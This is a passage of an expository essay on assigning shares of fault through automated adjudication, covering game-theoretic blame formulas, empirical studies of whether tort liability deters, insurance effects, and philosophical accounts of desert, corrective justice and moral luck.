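The pair performed best when the supervisor's model of its partner was accurate, so the supervisor should have received the least blame in that case. It did under marginal contribution and average participation. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the supervisor could have lowered its blame by believing something false about its partner.

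Their other simulation tested failures of coordination. Four agents moved along a track with two levels and earned a reward at each step if enough of them chose the lower level, but they always chose the upper one. The agents' choices counted for different amounts toward a threshold, which the researchers varied so that success needed at least one, two, three or four agents. The settings imply the following totals, as percentages of the avoidable loss.

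| Agents needed | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 7 |

Marginal contribution is the only one of the five formulas with full performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame when success would have required two agents to change their conduct, because neither could have achieved anything by changing alone. A formula that never blamed anyone would also satisfy performance monotonicity, so an adjudicator built for deterrence needs to check how much blame a formula assigns as well as which way blame moves when an agent's performance changes.

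### When nobody knows exactly what the parties did

The formulas so far require knowing how everyone behaved, which in practice the adjudicator has to estimate from incomplete evidence. The simplest approach is to make a point estimate, a single best guess about each party's conduct, and apply the formula to it. In the simulations, this typically resulted in too much blame for an agent, and the error grew as the evidence got worse.

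Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a property called Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It requires that no party get more blame under uncertainty than it would if the adjudicator knew the facts. To achieve this with the Shapley value, the adjudicator calculates each party's blame under every plausible account of what happened and assigns that party the lowest figure. A milder approach uses the plausible account in which the parties together performed best. This keeps total blame from being too high, but one party may still get too much.

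Suppose the van's speed record is missing, so it is unclear whether the driver was speeding. The driver's lowest plausible score is zero, while the cyclist's share stays at 12 percent and the operator's at 59. If the driver was in fact speeding, 29 percent of the blame is assigned to nobody. Rescaling the other shares to total 100 percent would raise the cyclist's to 17 and the operator's to 83, so both would bear more blame because the record is missing. Full allocation therefore conflicts with giving every party the benefit of the doubt.

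But leaving the 29 percent unassigned would mean that, on a loss of 100,000, the cyclist collects about 59,000 instead of 88,000. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, where the victim does not have to pay when a guilty person goes free. In a civil claim the victim does, which is a good reason to hesitate before adopting his ratio there. Triantafyllou and colleagues also acknowledge that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

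Some formulas handle uncertainty better than others. In the Blackstone-consistent versions, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. The Blackstone-consistent versions can also take longer to compute. On a laptop, the Shapley value for the four-agent simulation took about 2 seconds with known conduct and about 92 seconds in its Blackstone-consistent form. The number of possible groups doubles with each added party, so 20 parties can form more than a million groups. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) addresses this problem.

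### From average performance to a single accident

These formulas score the parties' conduct by how well it would work out on average, whereas a court judges a single crash. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses single outcomes, which raise harder questions about causation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. A widely used definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

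Their own definition accounts for what each agent was reacting to. In a simulated card game, correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the formula. They also added a safeguard that stops an agent from lowering its responsibility by making more mistakes that someone would have had to correct. A deeper difficulty is that several causal models can fit the same data equally well and still imply different outcomes if somebody had acted differently. Two adjudicators could therefore apply the same formula to identical crash statistics and reach different shares of blame.

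*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the effect of one action among the agents whose later reactions passed it on. This could help in the van case, since the operator's schedule may have caused harm partly by making the driver hurry.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have had an 80 percent chance of stopping and the second a 40 percent chance, and one car stopping would have been enough to prevent the crash. The first car gets a responsibility score of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The scores total 0.88, not 1, because there was a 12 percent chance that the cars would have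 crashed even if both had braked.

If both cars had had the weaker brakes, each would have scored 0.32. Better brakes therefore double a car's blame when it fails to use them. That makes sense as a judgement about wasted ability, but it gives an owner a reason not to improve the brakes if they doubt the car will brake in time. These side effects matter for the agents Mu and Najib also study, which weigh responsibility against reward when choosing what to do.

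All these methods need answers to "what if" questions, and a developer might ask a language model for them. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on teams of AI agents, where researchers can remove an agent and rerun the task. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, language models' predictions disagreed with the reruns in 30 to 52 percent of cases. Most of the errors were predictions of success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Nobody can rerun a road accident, so if an adjudicator relied on such predictions, its errors would be hard to detect.

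Lu and colleagues also found that removing one agent at a time, which is close to marginal contribution, was as good as methods like the Shapley value at identifying the most important agents, and used between a twelfth and half of the computation. But identifying those agents is easier than dividing a loss, and the flood case shows how badly the same shortcut can divide one.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves a different impossibility result. Once the AI agents in a group are autonomous enough and people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, no framework that places responsibility at a single point can meet all of the paper's four conditions for accountability.

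### What the theorem means for deterrence and desert

Someone who chooses the deterrence criterion has most reason to give up efficiency. The fixed shares in the previous section added up to 105 percent because they could not respond to conduct, but the tenants' problem persists even when the adjudicator knows exactly what everyone did. Decoupled payments, which need not add up to the loss, would deal with both problems.

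The desert criterion points towards giving up invariance instead. The second tenant ignored the leak in both versions of the story, and this was just as careless when the first tenant had locked the cellar. If the second tenant keeps some blame, the first tenant's share does not have to rise. Someone who thinks that people deserve blame only for harm they could have prevented will disagree.

None of the five formulas measures desert, because they score the effects of conduct and not how culpable it was. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a collision between two drivers. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident. The other was obeying the speed limit and would probably have avoided it by speeding. Their approach puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. They present it as a complement to judging people by rules, not a replacement.

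Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, come closer to culpability by including beliefs and costs. They compare what a person did, *a*, with an alternative, *b*. Blameworthiness relative to *b* is δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*), 0)]/*N*, where δ is how much more likely *a* made the harm than *b* would have, *c* is the cost of each action, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. Overall blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. Somebody who could have saved a life only by giving up their own therefore gets little blame if *N* is close to that cost.

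The probabilities in δ come from the person's beliefs before acting, so the second tenant is still to blame if they didn't know the cellar was locked. An adjudicator can also use the beliefs a person ought to have had. A drunk driver may sincerely think the drive is safe, and a doctor may not have read the warning about a drug, but neither mistake is an excuse. Intention is defined separately and does not affect the score, so a driver who sped for fun and one who sped to keep to a schedule would get the same blame if the risks and costs were equal.

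Choosing *N* is a moral judgement about how far the burden of a precaution excuses someone for not taking it. In the van case, with *N* at 1,000, the rescaled scores are 26 percent for the driver, 14 for the cyclist and 60 for the operator. With *N* at 400, they are 16, 22 and 62, so the cyclist is more to blame than the driver. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation but do not say how to set it.

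Their definition also fails when many people cause a harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will be empty if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so the definition assigns each almost no blame for the result. An earlier measure, from *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), spreads responsibility across a group, so each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one.

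Friedenberg and Halpern instead work out how blameworthy the whole group is, given how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among its members. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted passed. A member who could have changed their vote at a cost of 2,000 gets a score of 0.073, and one who could have changed it at a cost of 500 gets 0.120. A member who voted for the bill still gets 0.022, because they could have put pressure on the others.

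This method brings back efficiency, the requirement that all the group's blame go to its members. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject that requirement, since he compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than from a set amount of each. Friedenberg and Halpern also leave out how far each party departed from a legal norm, which courts consider and a desert-based adjudicator would need.

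## Testing whether a share of fault changes behaviour

The thresholds in the van case assume that people weigh costs. An adjudicator that sets shares of fault for deterrence needs to know whether real drivers and companies do. For more than forty years, economists and lawyers have looked for the effects of liability, mostly by comparing people who face it with people who don't. But there is very little evidence on what happens when a party's share moves from 30 to 40 percent, the kind of change an adjudicator can make.

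### Experiments on individuals

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to take various risks with other people's safety, such as lending a boat to house guests without life jackets. One group was told there would be no legal consequences, another that they could face a criminal fine, a third that they could be sued over any injury, and a fourth nothing about the law. The threat of a fine made the students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect.

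The legal scholar John Goldberg, who reviewed the study for the law site Jotwell, thinks the wording may explain the result. Students in the lawsuit group read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, only a chance of having to pay for injuries. Some students may have concluded that the law allowed it for a price, whereas negligence law forbids careless driving. The descriptions also gave no probability of being sued, so the study can't show how much a larger or more certain payment would change the answers.

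Students may also not behave as they predict. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, therefore ran experiments with real money on more than 200 people. In each group of five, four people chose between a harmless activity and a more profitable one that wiped out the fifth person's earnings. When liability applied, the wrongdoers split the cost of fully compensating the victim equally, so each would lose money if there were one or two of them but come out ahead if there were three or four.

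The participants responded strongly to the size of their share. In the version without a background story, very few would cause the harm alone or with one other person, but 92 percent would if two others joined in, and 96 percent if three did. These figures were higher than when there was no liability, perhaps because compensating the victim eased people's consciences. Most participants chose to cause the harm even without knowing what the others would choose.

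Dillbary and colleagues conclude that dividing liability among a group can encourage wrongdoing. However, if three wrongdoers each profit after paying their shares of the victim's full loss, they have gained more in total than the victim lost, so the deterrence criterion gives no reason to stop them. The more useful finding for an adjudicator is that people adjusted their behaviour to their share of liability when they knew exactly what it would cost them, which van drivers rarely know.

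Dillbary and colleagues also describe two earlier laboratory studies. In 1990 Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter had 113 people choose how much to spend on preventing an accident. When there was a standard of care, people spent what it required, as the economic model predicts. Under strict liability, they spent too much at first and too little later. Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel found that liability also discourages harm for reasons other than money, including a wish to avoid blame. If that holds outside the laboratory, a share of fault could influence a driver who pays none of the damages.

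### No-fault insurance and road deaths

Under no-fault motor insurance, injured people claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue. Sixteen American states had adopted it by 1975. If liability makes drivers careful, traffic deaths should have risen in those states. Deaths are a good measure because they are hard to hide.

*The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found that no-fault insurance was associated with a higher rate of fatal accidents. The paper allowed for differences between states, such as how much drivers sped and drank, and for the possibility that states' accident records influenced their choice of law. Without these adjustments, the fatal accident rate between 1982 and 1994 was about 15 percent lower in no-fault states than in the others, according to Knowledge at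 Wharton, a business school's magazine, but drivers in the other states sped and drank more.

Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could also have changed how people drove. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6 percent. Deaths also rose more where the law put tighter limits on suing. When they looked only at the four years around each change, which left far fewer observations, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

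The pattern is similar in Canada. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, compared four provinces that adopted no-fault with three that kept liability and estimated a rise of about 5 percent in fatal accidents. The rise was 6.3 percent in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people can't sue at all, and 4.1 percent in Saskatchewan, where they can sue above a monetary threshold. In Ontario, which allows lawsuits for injuries that meet a written description, Ghazal found no significant change.

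Other researchers disagree. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) examined the same 16 American adoptions of no-fault insurance with data from 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that they raised fatal accident rates. Cohen and Dehejia list two more studies that found no significant effect. They also report that when Paul Zador and Adrian Lund added more years of data to an early analysis that had found a rise in deaths, they got the opposite result.

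The true effect is probably between zero and about 6 percent. That is small compared with the van example, where a driver who stopped taking care because liability had ended would raise the chance of a crash by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3 percent. Car drivers also have a reason to be careful whatever the law says, because a crash could kill them. Van drivers risk much less in a collision with a bicycle, so liability might affect their care more, but these studies can't confirm it.

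### Comparative and contributory negligence

Research on the rules for dividing a loss is more relevant to an adjudicator. *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules* (White 1989) analysed rear-end collisions that had gone to court. The results suggest that drivers have stronger incentives to take care under contributory negligence, where any fault defeats a claim, than under comparative negligence, where the incentives are too weak. Shavell's basic model predicts no difference between the rules, but White's model allows for mistakes by courts, and the way a loss is split can then affect how much care drivers take.

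White used jury findings to measure how careful drivers were. Best and Donohue later found that jurors adjust their findings to the legal rule, so a difference in recorded carelessness could come from jurors as well as drivers. Also, few collisions reach court, and those that do are unusual. An automated adjudicator that learned from its own verdicts would have both problems.

### Doctors and hospitals

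Medical liability offers better comparisons. In the American military health system, serving members treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligent care. Their dependants can, and so can anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to study the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

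If this is right, liability was making doctors spend money on precautions that did little good. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and their measurements could have missed a small harm. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* reaches a compatible conclusion from national surveys of hospital stays and public health, estimating that liability improves care modestly at most.

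Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found more deterrence, because hospitals had more preventable accidents and errors when states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Both findings could be true, since liability might lead doctors to order useless tests and hospitals to prevent mistakes. A reviewer of an earlier draft, also writing for Jotwell, called the evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

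Some research suggests that liability can increase deaths. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimate that American laws limiting liability between 1981 and 2000 led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people took more care of themselves when they expected less compensation. Not every law had this effect, and one kind of reform was associated with more deaths. An adjudicator that raised a manufacturer's shares of fault and tracked only that manufacturer's accidents would miss any deaths that higher prices caused elsewhere.

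### Certainty and severity

In the economic model, a guaranteed 20 percent share of the fault deters a driver exactly as much as a one in four chance of an 80 percent share. Research on crime suggests that people respond to the two differently. The criminologist Daniel Nagin and later reviewers have generally concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

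That research concerns police and prisons, so it may not carry over to compensation. If it does, an adjudicator would deter more carelessness by reliably identifying careless parties than by increasing their shares of fault. Multiplying damages to make up for injurers who escape liability, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, would also deter less than their formula implies.

### What insurance does to a share

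Insurance shields people from the direct cost of a verdict that is supposed to change their behaviour. If an insured van driver is found 30 percent at fault for a 100,000 loss, the insurer pays the 30,000. The driver pays only if the insurer then raises the premium.

Suppose the insurer adds 400 a year for three years after any crash in which the driver was more than half at fault. The driver then pays an extra 1,200 whether their share is 51 or 100 percent, and nothing extra if it is 50. Since the yearly chance of a crash is at most 3 percent, the expected surcharge is at most 36 a year, far less than the 300 that slowing down costs. Even an adjudicator that never made a mistake couldn't make slowing down worthwhile unless the surcharge after each crash totalled more than 10,000. Anyone setting shares for deterrence therefore needs to know the insurer's pricing rules, which may take into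 account only whether the share is above a threshold.

*How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) shows that liability rules affect what drivers spend on car insurance, which fell by 12 percent after states repealed no-fault. But premiums give a driver a reason to slow down only if they depend on that driver's own record, not if they change for everybody in the state.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimated how being insured affects driving. Compulsory insurance cut the proportion of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. From this, they estimated that road deaths rise by 2 percent for each percentage point fall in that proportion. This effect seems too large, because if the newly insured drivers had been as dangerous as average, they would have had to become about three times as dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that these drivers may have been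 riskier to begin with. They found no clear rise in deaths from compulsory insurance overall, possibly because drivers who illegally stayed uninsured drove more carefully.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, also found more road deaths where states raised the minimum insurance drivers must carry.

### Drivers and fleets

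A driver with a 3 percent yearly risk of crashing has a crash about once in 33 years and could retire without ever seeing how an adjudicator divides fault. At the same risk, a company with 500 vans has about 15 crashes a year. Slowing its schedule should prevent about five of them, and the company can compare the saving with the cost.

A fleet operator may also bear part of each loss itself. Suppose it pays the first 25,000 it owes for each crash and its insurer pays the rest. If its share of fault is 25 percent or more, a careless operator expects to pay 750 a year for each van, well above the 200 that a slower schedule costs. Raising its share from 25 to 60 percent would cost its insurer more but would not directly change the operator's incentive.

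Hospitals, manufacturers and bars also meet the same risks repeatedly. Dillbary and colleagues cite research finding that liability deters businesses that serve alcohol. An adjudicator should therefore estimate separately how each kind of party responds to liability, much as Schwartz (1994) considered motorists, doctors, employers and manufacturers one at a time in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*. If a company's size predicts its response better than its conduct does, an adjudicator who assigns blame by deterrent effect will tend to give more attention to large companies.

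### How much data an adjudicator would need

To measure the driver's response, a researcher could compare two groups of vans whose drivers expect different shares. Suppose the larger share persuades every driver in one group to slow down, which cuts the yearly risk of a crash from 3 to 2.5 percent. The usual formula for the number of van-years needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

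where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the shares had no effect, chance would still produce an apparent one in 5 percent of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 16,800 van-years in each group. One group would have about 504 crashes and the other about 420, and chance could easily move that difference by 30 in either direction.

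Smaller effects require far more data, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of vans.

| Change in the yearly risk of a crash | What might produce it | Van-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 percent | Every operator slows its schedule | 3,800 |
| 3 to 2.5 percent | Every driver slows down | 16,800 |
| 3 to 2.82 percent | An effect of 6 percent, as in Cohen and Dehejia's estimate for no-fault | 136,900 |
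| 3 to 2.95 percent | One driver in ten slows down | 1.8 million |

These figures assume that each van's risk is independent, but vans in one fleet share a schedule and a manager. With 100 vans in each fleet and a correlation of only 0.01 between vans within a fleet, the 16,800 becomes about 33,400. The researcher would also need a separate estimate for each party and each type of accident, and premiums might take years to respond.

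### Who could run the experiment

Few organisations that decide disputes could collect this much data. Large insurers are better placed to do so, because they know who is insured, for how long and what claims have been made. An adjudicator could get this information only through an agreement with insurers, who have their own interest in how the adjudicator divides fault.

The experiment would also have to vary what parties expect before a crash. If the adjudicator changed shares at random only after crashes, the results would show how people behave after receiving a verdict, but not how everyone else behaves. That design would also need many more vans. Following 16,800 blamed drivers in each group for a year would require 33,600 crashes, the number that 1.12 million vans have in a year.

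Existing law leaves little room for such an experiment. The British Act ties a reduction in damages to the claimant's share in the responsibility, and a randomly chosen reduction would not reflect that share. Lord Reed's view that several percentages can be reasonable might allow an adjudicator to choose randomly between, say, 40 and 50 percent, if a legislature approved. But a ten-point difference would probably have a small effect, so the experiment would need a very large number of cases to detect it. There is also the question of whether it is fair to use one party's case to influence others.

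An insurer could avoid the legal problem by leaving every share of fault unchanged and randomly choosing which fleets receive a clear explanation of how the adjudicator sets the shares. If the explanation didn't affect crashes, small changes to the shares probably wouldn't either, unless the fleets already understood the rules.

Researchers could also study changes that weren't made for research. For example, they could compare left-turn collisions with other kinds before and after the Korean insurance association raised the base share of fault for unprotected left turns. But the association was following recent court judgments, so insurers may have begun adjusting earlier. New traffic signals or safer cars could reduce left-turn collisions at the same time, and many drivers have probably never seen the chart. The studies of no-fault had similar difficulties, even though they measured deaths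 and had decades of data.

### Ways the estimate can mislead

A system designed to reduce reported claims can do so without preventing any crashes. Suppose a higher share of fault leads operators to pay a fifth of injured cyclists privately, so that nobody reports those crashes. The recorded risk falls from 3 to 2.4 percent while the real risk stays the same. That false effect is larger than the real effect of every driver slowing down, and more data would only strengthen the apparent evidence for it. Operators would find it harder to suppress hospital records, but fewer crashes are serious enough to appear in them, so the study would need more vans.

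Crash counts also leave out the cost of preventing crashes. A system that tracked only crashes would count the wasteful second crew member in the earlier example as a success, just as one that tracked only patients' injuries would miss the spending that Frakes and Gruber found. Crashes can also fall because people give up cycling. An adjudicator using the deterrence criterion therefore has to measure precautions, deliveries and journeys as well as accidents.

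The system's verdicts also change the data it learns from. Once operators can predict their shares of fault, they will probably settle ordinary cases, leaving mostly unusual ones for the adjudicator. Some may also stop keeping records of schedules that would increase their share. In the remaining cases, drivers might then appear to cause most crashes. A system retrained on those cases would shift more blame to drivers, giving operators even less reason to slow down.

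The system can also draw the wrong conclusion when deterrence is working. If the threat of liability has already persuaded every driver to slow down, cutting a driver's share of fault from 40 to 30 percent changes nothing, and the system may infer that drivers don't respond to liability. If it then keeps reducing the share, drivers will start speeding again once it is too low to deter them. To guard against this, the organisation running the system can keep its rule fixed for several years at a time, leave some regions on the old rule when it makes a change, and record which version of the rule applied to each case.

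## Setting shares by what each party deserves

An adjudicator that sets shares by desert needs evidence about one crash, especially about what each party knew, intended and could control. It does not need data from thousands of vans. Philosophers developed most of the theory of desert to justify punishment.

### What blameworthiness depends on

Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) is the classic account of retributive desert, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs. Kant held that a court may punish people only because they have committed a crime, never merely to benefit them or society. He thought that if the inhabitants of an island decided to disband and scatter across the world, they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though no society would remain to benefit.

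The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a modern version in *Placing Blame* (1997). *Unjustified Retribution* (2014) quotes his view that we should punish offenders "because and only because they deserve to be punished". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* supports this view with a thought experiment in which a judge could spare a criminal from prison if the criminal regularly posed in prison clothes for online videos, which would deter others just as well. Many people still feel the criminal should get a harsher sentence.

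Joel Feinberg's essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) applies more directly to compensation, because Feinberg counted liability among the things a person can deserve. He argued that saying a person deserves something because it would serve the public interest misuses the word "deserve". An adjudicator therefore can't add ten percentage points to the driver's share as a warning to other drivers and call the result deserved.

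The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates desert from entitlement, which depends on social or legal institutions. Under a 51 percent bar, a cyclist who was 52 percent at fault is entitled to nothing but may still deserve to have someone else bear 48 percent of the loss.

An adjudicator judging how blameworthy the van driver was would consider whether the driver knew the van was over the speed limit, and why the driver was speeding. Rushing an injured colleague to hospital is a better reason than earning a bonus. The adjudicator would also consider how much control the driver had, since a jammed accelerator would remove most of the blame, and what anyone could fairly expect of the driver, which could depend on whether it was the driver's second day in the job or tenth year.

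Carelessness is an awkward case for this approach because careless people often don't choose to do anything wrong. *The Problem with Negligence* (2009) says that philosophers had written almost nothing about responsibility for negligent harm outside legal theory. Amaya's *Negligence* argues that such conduct matters morally even when the person never thought about the risk. One common explanation traces the fault to an earlier choice, such as the cyclist's decision not to pack a spare light. Hart's explanation is that people can be to blame for a lapse if they had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. On his test, a driver who failed to notice the speedometer is still blameworthy, though probably less so than one who read it and carried on.

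### Why many theorists of tort reject desert

Under corrective justice, the wrongdoer's blameworthiness does not determine the size of the repair. Kaiserman (2016) sets out the usual structure in *Cause and Context*. Everyone has a first duty not to wrongfully contribute to harming others. Anyone who breaches it acquires a second duty, to restore the victim to the position they would have been in without the harm.

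Kaiserman illustrates this with a company, Big Corp, and a householder, Greta. In one case, Big Corp neglects its old equipment, which short-circuits and burns down Greta's house. In another, Big Corp is just as careless with the equipment, but lightning starts the fire. Big Corp owes Greta the full cost of her house in the first case and nothing in the second. If liability followed desert, such a large difference would be hard to justify.

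Corrective justice theorists disagree about why the second duty exists. Jules Coleman holds that it exists because people should repair the wrongful losses they cause. Arthur Ripstein starts from fair terms for sharing risk. On his view, someone who imposes more risk than those terms allow owns that risk, and so must bear the loss if it turns out badly. Weinrib refuses to justify tort law by any outside goal. Oberdiek (2012) calls this approach formalism, which puts the law's own concepts and reasoning ahead of whether it achieves some independent purpose.

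John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed a rival account, civil recourse theory, which holds that the law gives injured people the power to demand redress from whoever wronged them and lets them decide whether to use it. In *Tort Law and Responsibility* (2014), they argue that even many corrective justice theories have obscured the importance of responsibility in tort. If they are right, an automated adjudicator should answer the complaint that the cyclist actually brings. A system that scanned dashcam footage and billed everyone at fault would take away the victim's choice of whether to pursue them.

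### A moment of carelessness and a huge loss

In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, Waldron (1995) imagines two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance away from the road at a shoe sale. Nothing happens to Fortune. Fate fails to see that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate.

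This is a case of moral luck, in which people's responsibility depends on things outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* contrasts judging people this way with the control principle, under which we should assess people morally only for what they control. Few people apply the principle consistently, and a natural extension of it would rule out morally assessing anyone, since no one controls their own upbringing or the situations they meet.

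| View | Fortune | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, counting only what each driver controlled | Slightly to blame | Slightly to blame |
| Desert, counting results as well | Slightly to blame | More to blame, because of the injury |
| Corrective justice | Owes nothing | Owes Hurt the full loss |
| Civil recourse | Owes nothing | Owes redress if Hurt demands it |

Moore counts results toward blame, so he would blame Fate more than Fortune. Enoch and Marmor (2007) argue the opposite in *The case against moral luck*. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, separates how much to blame Fate from whether Fate must repair the harm. The two drivers could be equally blameworthy even though only one has a victim to compensate.

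Even so, a bill for 5 million dollars is a harsh consequence of one glance. Keating cites a 1970 American government study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C. made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving. Almost every driver therefore does what Fate did, and very few face such a bill. The legal scholar Tony Honoré answered that people also get credit when their luck is good. He thought that a person of ordinary ability gains more from this arrangement over a lifetime than they lose. His argument is less persuasive for someone bankrupted by a single bad result.

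Keating prefers enterprise liability, which charges accidents to the activity that regularly produces them rather than to the individual who happened to slip. In the van case, the delivery business would pay for its crashes as a cost of making deliveries. This spreads the cost of bad luck, but it leaves little reason to work out what the driver deserved.

Luck affects how much people owe more than it affects their percentage share. Hurt did nothing wrong, so Fate's share is 100 percent whether Hurt has a bruise or a broken back. If the van driver's share is 60 percent, the driver pays 3,000 when the loss is 5,000, and 60,000 when the same conduct causes a loss of 100,000. No choice of percentages can make both payments proportionate to the driver's blame.

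An auditor can test a system by changing only the severity of the cyclist's injury. The shares should stay the same. People who think results increase blame can also accept this test, as long as a worse injury raises everybody's blame in the same proportion. If the driver's share rises as the injury gets worse, the system is probably responding to the injury and not to the driver's conduct.

### Whether blame divides into fractions of 100

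A share of 60 percent seems to be part of a fixed quantity of blame. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, attacked a similar assumption, the share-of-the-total view, on which each person who helps produce a result counts as producing a fraction of it. In one of his cases, four people together can save a hundred lives, but all hundred will die if any of the four stays away. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. On the share-of-the-total view, joining the other three counts as saving only 25 lives, so that person should save the fifty. But fifty more people would then die than if that person had joined the other three.

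Parfit argued that people should consider what difference their act makes, which in this case is a hundred lives for each of the four. These differences add up to 400 lives, although only a hundred people were in danger. In a more ordinary example from the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins by two votes to one. The debater and each of the two judges who voted for them made the difference between winning and losing.

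Parfit's argument is about what people should do, and it doesn't prevent a court from dividing damages. The cyclist's loss is a fixed sum, so the payments towards it can add up to 100,000. Blame has no fixed total. If two people plan and carry out a murder together, each deserves a murderer's sentence, not half of one. Liability need not add up to 100 percent either. In another of Kaiserman's cases, two companies negligently start separate fires that reach Greta's house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have done the same damage. He considers both companies fully liable, though Greta can collect her loss only once.

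Percentages that add up to 100 show only how culpable the parties were relative to each other. Two drivers who each slightly exceed the speed limit get 50 percent each, and so do two drunk drivers racing through a town. If a third drunk driver joins the race, the first two drivers' shares fall to 33 percent, though they are no less blameworthy. A verdict based on desert should therefore also state separately how serious each party's fault was, for example slight, moderate or gross.

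Courts also consider how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm, so an adjudicator might try to calculate the shares from causation alone. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. They measure its degree of contribution with a generalised version of the normalised Banzhaf index, which rescales the Banzhaf scores to total 100 percent.

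Suppose three factories dump waste into a river, and three tonnes are enough to kill the fish. The first dumps two tonnes and the others one each. Three combinations of factories dump enough to kill the fish: the first and second, the first and third, and all three together. The first factory is necessary in every combination, while each of the others is necessary in only one. The index therefore assigns 60 percent to the first factory and 20 percent to each of the others, although the first dumped only half the waste. If it took four tonnes to kill the fish, each factory would get a third. These figures don't depend on whether the managers knew the waste was poisonous.

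Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If small fires started by Big Corp and another company merge and destroy Greta's house, and Big Corp's contribution is 40 percent, it owes her 40 percent of her loss. If the other company is insolvent, Greta bears the rest. Kaiserman responds that repairing wrongs is different from distributing losses fairly, and that tort law should only do the first. His principle does not set shares by desert, because it assigns the same percentage, for the same contribution, to a company that knew its equipment was dangerous and one that merely forgot to check.

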